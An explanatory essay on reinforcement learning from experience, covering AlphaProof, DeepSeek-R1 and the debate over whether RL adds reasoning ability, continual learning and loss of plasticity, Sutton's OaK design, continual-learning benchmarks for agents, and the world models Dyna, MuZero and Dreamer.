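One reason to agree with Silver and Sutton is that a word carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits, while the network's internal state may hold several thousand numbers. Later steps can look up some intermediate results, but only the token is fed back into the bottom of the network. An agent that could pass the numbers on directly would keep more of its own work. Silver and Sutton expect agents to discover such methods by trial and error, though people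 could then no longer simply read the agents' reasoning.

Silver and Sutton also want the agent to test its reasoning against what happens. For example, a health assistant choosing between recommending a local gym and a podcast would use its world model to predict how each recommendation would affect the user's sleep and heart rate, and what the user would say next. It would then make a recommendation, observe the result and correct the model. The agent could still use a language model's reasoning to propose actions or evaluate their predicted results.

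### What AlphaProof learned from

Silver co-wrote the full account of AlphaProof, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature* seven months after the essay. AlphaProof is an agent that works in Lean, a program for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The state is what the agent may assume and what it still has to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof.

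Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so a proof of 12 tactics has a return of −12, and shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into parts that need 5 and 9 further tactics, the return from that point is −9 rather than −14, because only the longer branch counts. This encourages the agent to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. A network suggests tactics and estimates the return from each state, and a search program uses both to decide which lines of proof to explore.

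Silver and Sutton's essay begins its account of the network's training with about a hundred thousand human proofs, but Hubert and colleagues describe an earlier stage. The network first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, a stage they call "an essential foundation". It then learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human-written proofs. It began to learn from its own attempts only after these two stages.

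A language model based on Google's Gemini supplied the problems for those attempts by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof practised proving or disproving them. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could practise disproving a false statement.

The two accounts count different things. The essay's hundred million are proofs that AlphaProof generated, while the 80 million in *Nature* are statements for it to attempt, and a statement can take many attempts or never be proved. The human figures are for proofs in the essay and for single steps in *Nature*. The accounts are compatible, but neither confirms the other's figures. The essay's omission of pretraining matters more, because a network that first learns to predict human-written text is a language model. Silver and Sutton's main example of learning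 from experience therefore began as a language model.

Reinforcement learning nonetheless improved AlphaProof substantially. The main phase used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. AlphaProof's success rate on problems it had not trained on rose throughout, and by the end it could solve about 30 per cent of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with a short search. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

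At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. It failed on the other two, both in combinatorics. Another Google DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, and together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model supplied hundreds of candidate answers, most of which AlphaProof quickly refuted.

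Each successful proof took two to three days, during which AlphaProof learned from variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions. On past IMO problems outside geometry, it solved 43.7 per cent with 12 chip-hours of search per problem, and 58.3 per cent with 500 chip-days of this extra learning per problem. AlphaProof therefore learns during use, but each run starts from the same main agent, so it lacks the continuous stream of experience that Silver and Sutton propose. Hubert and colleagues also caution that competition problems draw on a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematicians have to invent new ones.

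### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

DeepSeek-R1, the other main example, is a language model that solves problems in ordinary mathematical prose. Its developers introduced the "zero" setting, in which reinforcement learning starts from the base model produced by pretraining, with no stage in between where the model learns to imitate human-written solutions.

Soon after the essay appeared, other researchers questioned whether the strategies that models develop in this way are new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 measures how many it can solve when given 256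 tries at each.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, a base model might solve each of a test's two problems on 2 per cent of attempts. If training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises from 2 per cent to 45. Pass@256 falls from 99 per cent to 50, because the base model would almost certainly have solved both problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model can solve only the first.

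Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models from the Qwen and Llama families with up to 32 billion parameters, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
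| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, a hard American contest with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 in at least one of its attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample from a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the models find good solutions more often but did not teach them fundamentally new ways to reason.

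Some correct AIME answers could be lucky guesses, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. They could clearly judge six hard AIME problems that the base model had answered, and five of these had at least one sound solution. Lucky guesses are less of a concern for the programming results, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

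The narrowing is less uniform than their summary suggests. When they compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, all six trained models slightly beat the base model at pass@256, scoring 96.4 to 97.4 per cent against 96.2. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for improvement, but they show no loss of coverage. In the table above, the decline is small at 150 steps and grows as training continues on the same 2,000 problems, so some of it may come from repeated training on too few examples.

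The training algorithm helps to explain why new solutions are hard to find. Most of the models in the study used a method called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's score, or advantage, is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If three of sixteen attempts pass, the passing attempts get an advantage of about +2.1 and the others about −0.5. If all sixteen fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Training can therefore build only on solutions that the base model sometimes produces by chance. Yue and colleagues argue that the pretraining behind those early successes also keeps the search close to human-like answers.

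Even so, making existing skills more reliable can amount to a new ability on a longer task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It would complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 would be practically zero. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the model completes the task about 36 per cent of the time, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

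Later work points in a similar direction, but the argument was still going on in June 2026. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues in which language models learned to combine skills they already had from pretraining. It remains unclear how far they can learn entirely new ones. The same paper cites a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already gives reasonable probability to good answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title. A curriculum orders problems by difficulty, so that a model can master easier ones before it meets those it would otherwise always fail.

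AlphaProof supports Silver and Sutton's argument better than DeepSeek-R1 does. Its earlier versions could not catch up with the final one by searching more, which is roughly comparable to making more attempts. But AlphaProof had millions of problems to practise on, far more computation and a different algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference. Yue and colleagues leave open whether language models would surpass their base models with more training. They also suggest letting models act over several turns and learn from the results, and cite Silver and Sutton's essay for the idea.

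### Where grounded rewards are cheap

AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1 learned from rewards that a program could compute immediately. A test suite that takes one second to run can produce 86,400 results a day. A fitness agent that learns from one user's sleep gets one result a day, so it would take about 236 years to collect as many. A company with 86,400 users could collect that many in one night, but the results would come from people with different bodies and habits.

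Measurements from daily life are also noisy. If a user's sleep varies by about an hour from night to night, the agent needs roughly 144 nights on a plan to detect a ten-minute improvement with any confidence. A failed software test, by contrast, usually fails again when rerun.

Rewards are easiest to obtain in formal mathematics, programming and games, and almost as easy in engineering problems with good simulators. Online sales and clicks also provide fast, plentiful rewards, but they measure what a company wants more directly than what its customers want. Drug trials and school exams measure something closer to the real goal, but they take months or years, and failures harm people.

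Some of Silver and Sutton's examples look much harder than the essay suggests. They propose that an agent working on global warming could take its reward from measurements of carbon dioxide. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of it a year, so a project that saved 1,000 tonnes would reduce the total by one part in 40 million. The agent could not tell from atmospheric measurements whether the project had worked. It would need a local measurement or a model of the project's effects, and somebody would have to decide which one to trust.

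For other work, no measurement is available. A historian can check the dates in an essay but must judge whether its interpretation is fair. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes the failure of rule-based rewards to scale to complex tasks as a key limitation of current methods. Replacing the rules with a learned judge would cover more tasks but also bring back much of the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid.

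### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company is the largest investment so far in this design. Its stated aim is a superintelligence that never stops learning, and Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that he expects it to discover new forms of science, technology, government and economics for itself. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker* quotes him as saying that success would mean a law that explains all intelligence, as Darwin's theory explained all life.

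Investors funded the attempt well before there was a product. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* described funding talks, led by Sequoia Capital, that valued the company at about $4bn before the new money. The $1.1bn round that followed in April 2026 was Europe's largest seed investment, according to Kahn. Welingelichte Kringen names Nvidia, Google and a British state fund for AI among the investors. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company will also use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google's cloud service.

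In September 2026 the company added six people it calls cofounders, four of them from Google DeepMind. Three of those four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at StarCraft II. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, will lead the reinforcement learning work.

That experience suits the company's plan, reported by City AM, to train agents in simulations, where rewards come faster than they would from real users and mistakes do no harm. But Silver and Sutton wrote in their essay that agents trained this way had failed to move from closed problems to the open-ended ones outside simulation. The company will need simulations much richer than a game, or agents that keep learning after they leave them, and it has not explained publicly how it intends to provide either. Folha de Pernambuco describes the company as working in secrecy, and it declined to tell Kahn anything beyond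 confirming the new hires. Press coverage up to September 2026 describes its money, staff and computers, but not any agent it has built.

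## Learning that continues after deployment

Silver's company promises an agent that never stops learning, but developers of language models stop training before release. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, explain that developers don't simply continue training because new data usually has either too much or too little effect on a finished network. Developers with a lot of new data therefore tended to discard the old network and train another on the old and new data together, which cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

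### New learning that overwrites old

A neural network does not store each fact in its own place. The same weights contribute to many predictions, so a change that improves one can spoil another. Take a tiny network that predicts how many minutes a delivery will take:

time = w₁ × centre + w₂ × rain

Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In a wet month, every city-centre delivery takes 20 minutes, and training sets both weights to 10. In the dry month that follows, the same deliveries take 15 minutes. The rain input is now 0, so training does not change the rain weight, w₂, and raises the city-centre weight, w₁, to 15. When it next rains, the network predicts 25 minutes, although the deliveries still take 20. Training on both months together would have found weights that fit both, with w₁ at 15 and w₂ at 5.

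This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test for language-model agents, traces the discovery of the problem to experiments in 1989. In 2016 and 2017 researchers tried several remedies. One of them, replay, mixes stored old examples with the new ones, which would solve the delivery problem. Others penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, train the network to keep reproducing its old outputs, or add new parts to the network for new tasks.

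Sutton told Sequoia that forgetting is "totally curable". In his approach, each weight has its own step size, which sets how far a single example can move it, and the network learns these step sizes along with the weights. Most end up tiny, which protects what the weights already encode. The network also keeps generating new units (its small computing elements) and testing whether they help. In the delivery example, the two old weights would barely move, while a new unit active only in dry weather could learn to add five minutes, leaving the prediction for wet days at 20.

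The example works only if the network generates a suitable unit, which is much harder when there are billions of weights and nobody knows what is missing. Sutton hopes to combine the two ingredients successfully "in the next couple years". His co-founder Javed said developers could not add them to an existing language model, because the network has to learn its step sizes from the start of training. Trying them on a frontier model would therefore mean paying to train a new one.

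### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network can get worse at learning new tasks even when it does not need to remember old ones. Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity, and they tested for it with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired up its 1,000 kinds of object to make a series of tasks, so one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 others. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

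On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, networks trained in the standard way did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no intermediate layers. The decline appeared across a wide range of settings, though some delayed it.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. The continually trained network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 kinds and was 5 per cent less accurate at 100. Its training included the old images throughout, so forgetting cannot explain the gap.

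The most severe failure came in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using PPO, an algorithm developers have also used for preference training of language models. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the floor had not changed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode.

Most units in the failing networks had gone dormant. Training does not adjust a unit that outputs zero for every input, so the unit stays at zero. Training starts with random weights, which give the units varied roles, and the standard procedure does not restore that variety once it is lost.

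The remedy, continual backpropagation, restarts a few units as training continues. It keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes:

score ← 0.99 × score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.3. A dormant unit contributes nothing, and its score falls by 63 per cent in 100 updates. The algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the restart does not suddenly disturb the network's predictions. It then does not restart that unit again for a set number of updates, to give it time to become useful. In the 100-object experiment, the last layer had 512 units and the algorithm restarted about one of them every 200 updates, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity.

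A simpler method, penalizing large weights, also did well in the first experiment. This common deep learning practice let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. But the 18-layer network already had such a penalty and still lost plasticity.

These results establish the problem only for small networks. Dohare and colleagues said that a systematic study of large language models would be too expensive. They found in a test with handwritten digits that larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. The image experiments also don't support Sutton's claim about forgetting, because the first never returned to an earlier pair and the second kept the old images in the training data.

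### Learning from each moment once

The temporal-difference method that the delivery robot used to learn the value of its ramp needs only the latest step, so the agent can discard the data after updating its estimate. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes how researchers moved away from this practice when they began using deep networks. Their agents stored past steps in a replay buffer and trained on random samples from it, or collected experience from many simulations at once. Reusing steps reduces how much experience an agent has to collect. Random sampling also makes training more stable, because consecutive steps resemble one another, like the days of the dry month in the delivery example.

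Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, call the difficulty of learning without a buffer the stream barrier. Their Stream-X algorithms overcome it in a range of standard tests. They rescale observations and rewards to a steady range, stabilise the network's internal representation, and limit how far any one step can move the weights. They also use eligibility traces, an older device that lets a new result correct earlier estimates without storing the steps that led to it:

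δ = r + γ × v(new state) − v(old state)

z ← γλz + (how v(old state) changes with each weight)

w ← w + αδz

Here v is the estimated value, δ is the error in the estimate, α is the step size, and z is the trace, a fading record of which weights contributed to recent estimates. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, a state visited one step earlier receives 72 per cent of the correction, and one visited three steps earlier receives 37 per cent.

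One Stream-X agent learned the video game Pong from the screen image while running on a microcontroller, the sort of cheap chip found in household appliances. Another had to keep walking as the friction of the floor changed, and it recovered better than PPO and a second standard algorithm.

Streaming still wastes data, since the agent uses each step only once. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) got more from each step by also training the agent to predict its own future internal representations. Their agents beat earlier streaming methods on three sets of games and trained on a few ordinary processor cores. Robots have learned to reach for targets and navigate a room through streaming, but *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* describes four-legged walking and handling objects as harder to learn from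 scratch this way.

An agent without a buffer of past experience also cannot use replay, one of the main defences against forgetting. It has to preserve old skills in its weights alone, so Sutton's plans depend heavily on his method for preventing forgetting.

### OaK, step by step

OaK, short for options and knowledge, is Sutton's design for a complete agent that learns this way. It belongs to the Alberta Plan, a 12-step research programme from 2022. Its second step is continual learning in deep networks, which Sutton told Sequoia "unlocks everything else". The later steps deal with abstraction. In a lecture at MIT reported by The Tech (2026), Sutton argued that the world is too big for designers to supply the right abstractions in advance, so the agent must find them while it runs.

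According to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of one of Sutton's talks, every component of the agent learns continually and every weight has its own learned step size. The agent also builds abstractions in five steps, which the delivery robot can illustrate:

1. The agent constructs a feature, a quantity computed from what it observes. One such feature might be high whenever the lift doors are open. No designer has told the robot what a lift is.
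2. It sets itself a subproblem, which is to make that feature high without giving up too much ordinary reward on the way.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem. An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop. Here the robot drives to the lift, presses the button and waits, and the option ends when the doors open.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts the result of following it to the end. From the post room, the option might take 30 seconds, use up one unit of reward in battery charge, and succeed nine times in ten.
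5. It plans with the option models, by chaining "open the lift" to other options and comparing the predicted totals.

A five-minute trip at ten motor commands a second takes 3,000 commands. With only four choices at each moment, there are about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ possible sequences, far too many to search. With ten options to choose from at each step, there are only 100,000 possible five-option plans. Conventional planners also shrink the search this way, but they use abstractions that engineers wrote, whereas an OaK agent would have to discover and keep revising its own.

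The first step is the hardest because an agent can compute endless features from a camera image, and nearly all of them would make useless subproblems, such as turning until the left half of the picture is slightly darker than the right. Each poor choice wastes the time needed to learn an option and a model for it. Sutton calls the design "a vision and inklings" of how to carry out the steps, and the abstract refers to many separate works that contribute to it, not a finished agent.

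### Routes that keep the language model

Most developers who want continual learning start from a trained language model. *Continual Learning Exam* describes the possibilities in one formula:

(θ, s) ← U(θ, s, e)

After deployment, many current agents use new experience to update only the information they store outside their weights. Sutton objects that the weights never change.

The simplest way to change s is to leave everything in the context, so that the model rereads its earlier attempts and their results before each new action. Nothing is lost until the context is full, but an agent that handles 100,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token context in ten days, and the rereading costs money with each action.

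An agent with written memory records lessons, facts about the user or reusable pieces of code, and later retrieves the ones that seem relevant. A note such as "prices in this database are in cents" takes up little space, and a person can read or delete it. Skills such as recognising a badly designed experiment are much harder to write down, and a note may mislead the agent once it is out of date.

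Developers can also retrain a model at intervals on records of its use. Javed told Sequoia that Cursor, which makes programming tools, does this for its autocomplete model, making one update from many users' data. He considers this an inefficient kind of continual learning. A user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data, and Javed would prefer each user to have a separate version. WIRED's *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* reports that Ronak Malde, whose company Trajectory works on such feedback loops, sees Cursor's regular retraining as a core reason for the rapid spread of AI programming tools.

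The most ambitious route changes the weights during use. In test-time training, the system turns the input it is processing into a small training exercise and uses it to adjust some of its weights. *Nested Learning* (2025), a paper from Google, treats a network as a set of learning processes nested inside one another. It presents a module called HOPE, which learns its own rule for updating itself. HOPE's memory spans a continuous range instead of the usual division into short-term and long-term storage. The paper reports promising results in language modelling, absorbing new knowledge and reasoning over long texts, but these tests are much shorter than months of work for one user.

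Investors are also funding more radical attempts. Core Automation, which Jerry Tworek founded after leaving OpenAI, was seeking up to $500 million in August 2026, according to Axios (2026). The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company is developing learning algorithms to go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and intends to automate its own research first.

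The companies that want to replace language models disagree about whether to use pretraining. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, their announcement of Sequoia's investment, that Silver's system will use none. Javed told the same two investors that "we can do as much pre-training as we want," provided that the model keeps learning afterwards.

### Measuring whether agents improve with use

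A system that really learned during use would pass three tests. It would keep its old skills, which a developer could check by repeating January's tasks in December. It would outperform an identical copy that lacked its experience, by a margin that grew with use. And its improvement would take less computation than getting the same result by retraining the model or reprocessing its whole history.

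Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured the second of these directly. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It earns more reward the fewer trial queries it needs. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false. Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

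gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 without experience and 55 with it, out of 100, has a gain of 25 per cent. These are some of their results, averaged over the six tasks:

| Method | Model | Gain (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compresses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
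| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Notepad kept by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the plain history beat the notepad and the playbook, but Mem0 matched its gain and cost, though with a lower overall score. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad produced a slightly larger gain than the plain history, 9.4 per cent against 6.2. More worryingly, some agents held on to early mistakes after feedback had contradicted them, and GPT-5.4 with its whole history in context adapted within each phase of a task but carried almost nothing over when conditions changed.

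Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files between problems, and another started afresh each time. The speed score in the table is higher when an agent finds good solutions earlier, and all figures are on a 100-point scale.

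| Agent's model | Final score when starting afresh | Change in speed score with experience | Change in final score with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

Experience made all five agents faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. The experienced copies led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time allowed, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from producing a first working solution sooner, as one would expect of an agent that can reuse its own code. The smaller gains in speed may be partly due to chance, because Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison for only one agent, and its speed gains varied by up to 7 points.

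They also tested whether the content of a memory matters by giving agents summaries of lessons from either earlier problems in the same series or an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and irrelevant lessons led to similar final gains over having no lessons. In one case, very specific notes kept Sonnet 4.6 working on a weaker type of model.

*Continual Learning Exam* covers longer sequences of office and technical work. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, a chip engineer's assistant lists the bug fixes that affect an old processor, then needs that list to test, patch and certify the design and to warn customers about chips already sold. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2 per cent of the 600 levels with one attempt at each and 47.7 per cent in a separate run that allowed a second attempt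 after feedback. It finished all five levels in 28 of the tasks.

That number is low mostly because the agent has to pass five levels in a row. Opus 5 passed 86 per cent of first levels, then 66, 69, 85 and 70 per cent of the second to fifth levels it reached. The later levels have longer checklists, so a steady pass rate could hide some learning. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring that learning would require comparing the agent with one whose memory is reset before each task.

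None of the three benchmarks included a system that changes its weights during use or checked whether agents kept their older skills. Their results show that notes and long contexts bring modest gains over short periods. This is roughly what Sutton would predict, but the results provide no evidence that his alternative would do better.

Some forms of that alternative could be too expensive. If every user had a separate copy of a trillion-weight model, each copy would take up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. The developer would also have to work out how to test millions of models that keep changing. A small set of extra weights for each user would take up far less space. Javed concedes that Oak Lab's target of running a trillion weights on 20 watts is impossible with current memory chips, and he expects reaching it to take five to ten years. He also expects systems of this kind to perform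 worse than today's models at first, so he thinks the large laboratories, which have products to sell, will not build them.

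## World models trained for reward: Dyna, MuZero and Dreamer

OaK plans with models that the agent has learned, an idea Sutton published in 1991 in a design called Dyna. After each real action, a Dyna agent uses the observed reward and next state to update both its value estimates and its world model. Before acting again, it selects states it has already visited, uses the model to predict what an action there would lead to, and updates its value estimates as though the predicted step had happened.

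Suppose the delivery robot starts with every value at 0 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, replaces each estimate with its new target. On its first trip it receives −1 for climbing the ramp, 0 for crossing the hall and 10 for handing over the parcel. Afterwards only the estimate for the recipient's desk is right, at 10. The bottom of the ramp is at −1 because the estimate for the top was still 0 when the robot updated it. With γ = 0.9 and real steps alone, the robot needs a second trip to raise the top of the ramp to 9 and a third to raise the bottom to 7.1. A Dyna agent can make both corrections after one trip by simulating the hall crossing and then the climb.

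A model this simple is a list of remembered steps, so it works much like replay. A neural network can also predict steps the agent has never taken, such as climbing the ramp with a heavier parcel, which makes it more useful than a stored record but less reliable.

### MuZero plans without the rules

A world model can also help at the moment of decision. AlphaZero chose its moves by searching ahead with the actual rules of chess or Go. MuZero, a later DeepMind system that Silver helped to build, learns a model to use in place of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide that model into three functions:

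representation: s₀ = h(observations so far)

dynamics: (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

prediction: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

The representation function, h, turns the board or the screen into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action (p) and an estimated value (v). Once h has run on the real position, the search can look many moves ahead without observing the board or screen again.

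The search grows a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts at the present state and follows promising actions down the tree until it reaches a state that it hasn't examined. It evaluates that state with f and passes the result back up to every action along the path. In simplified form, the simulation picks the action with the highest

score = average value so far + p × √N / (1 + n)

where N counts the simulations that have passed through the state and n counts those that took this action. Say a position has two moves and the search has run 100 simulations from it. Ninety tried the first move, which has an average value of 0.6 and a probability of 0.6. Ten tried the second, with 0.5 and 0.4. The scores are 0.67 and 0.86, so the next simulation tries the neglected second move. MuZero ran 800 simulations for each move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, then chose among actions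 according to how often the search had taken them.

MuZero trains the three functions together. It takes a stretch of a stored game and runs its model forward five steps, using the actions played in that game. Training pushes the predicted rewards towards the real ones and the action probabilities towards the search's choices. It pushes the predicted values towards the game's result or, in Atari, towards the rewards that followed plus a later value estimate. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network improves by learning to match it, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

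This training does not require the hidden state to hold enough information to redraw the screen. A planner compares only totals of reward and value, so a model that gets those totals right leads to the same choices as a perfect copy of the game. If the colour of the carpet never affects a delivery, the robot's model can leave it out. Leaving out details becomes a disadvantage when the task changes. A model that learned only to predict delivery rewards had no training signal for tracking the lights, and would need more training before the robot could plan to switch them off.

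MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is a human tester's score, its median score was 2,041 per cent. The best earlier method, which had no model, reached 1,921 per cent. MuZero needed 20 billion frames, more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version that used less data, by repeatedly searching its old games with its newest network, scored 731 per cent from 200 million frames, or 39 days of play. The best earlier agent trained on that many frames scored 431 per cent.

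Planning helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules, even when the search ran for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate in Atari.

### Dreamer trains its policy in imagination

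Like Dyna, the Dreamer series uses a world model to train the agent between real actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3, which acts from its policy without looking ahead.

DreamerV3's world model compresses each image into a short code. From the codes and actions so far, it predicts the next code, the reward, and whether the episode continues. Policy training begins from a state in the agent's stored experience. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, and the policy picks again, for about 15 steps. The value function then estimates everything that would follow. Working backwards from the last step, Dreamer calculates the return at each one as

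R = r + γ(0.05v′ + 0.95R′)

where v′ is the value function's estimate for the next state and R′ is the return calculated from that state. Actions that lead to a higher return than the value function expected become more likely, and the others less likely. In Minecraft, which runs at 20 steps a second, 15 steps last three quarters of a second, so nearly all of the agent's foresight has to come from the value function.

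Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct the original image from its code. Hafner and colleagues tested its training signals and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction, and less on predicting reward and value. That fits Dawid and LeCun's point that rewards carry little information. Reconstruction isn't necessary, since MuZero works without it, but it can help a great deal. LeCun's JEPA learns by predicting abstract representations instead of reconstructing images or predicting reward and value.

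DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including simulated robots, mazes and Atari games, and outperformed a wide range of specialised algorithms. On Atari, it beat MuZero using a fraction of the computation.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Researchers often test such agents by having them find a diamond in Minecraft, a video game that generates a new random world each time. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to gather wood, make tools, dig for stone and iron, smelt the iron and mine the diamond. DreamerV3 has a discount factor of 0.997, which gives a reward 24,000 steps away a weight of less than 10⁻³¹. Its designers therefore chose twelve milestones, from the first log to the diamond, and the agent learned how to reach them by receiving a reward of 1 for each.

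All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the other algorithms in the comparison did. The DreamerV3 agents learned without human recordings but had simplified controls, including ready-made commands for crafting items and an easier way to break blocks.

Dreamer 4 did not have that help and never practised in the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, started from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. They first trained a world model to predict the video, then added a policy that imitated the players and a network that predicted rewards. Finally, they improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Developers train language models in much the same order. DreamerV3 fits the description of an experience-driven agent better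 than Dreamer 4 does.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of human play |
| Size of model | 200 million weights | 2 billion weights |
| Hardware | One A100 chip for 8.9 days | 256 to 1,024 TPU-v5p chips |
| Length of an episode | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The Dreamer 4 paper gives the figure of 1,400 hours, or 58 days, which matches 100 million steps at 20 steps a second. The DreamerV3 paper gives about 100 days.

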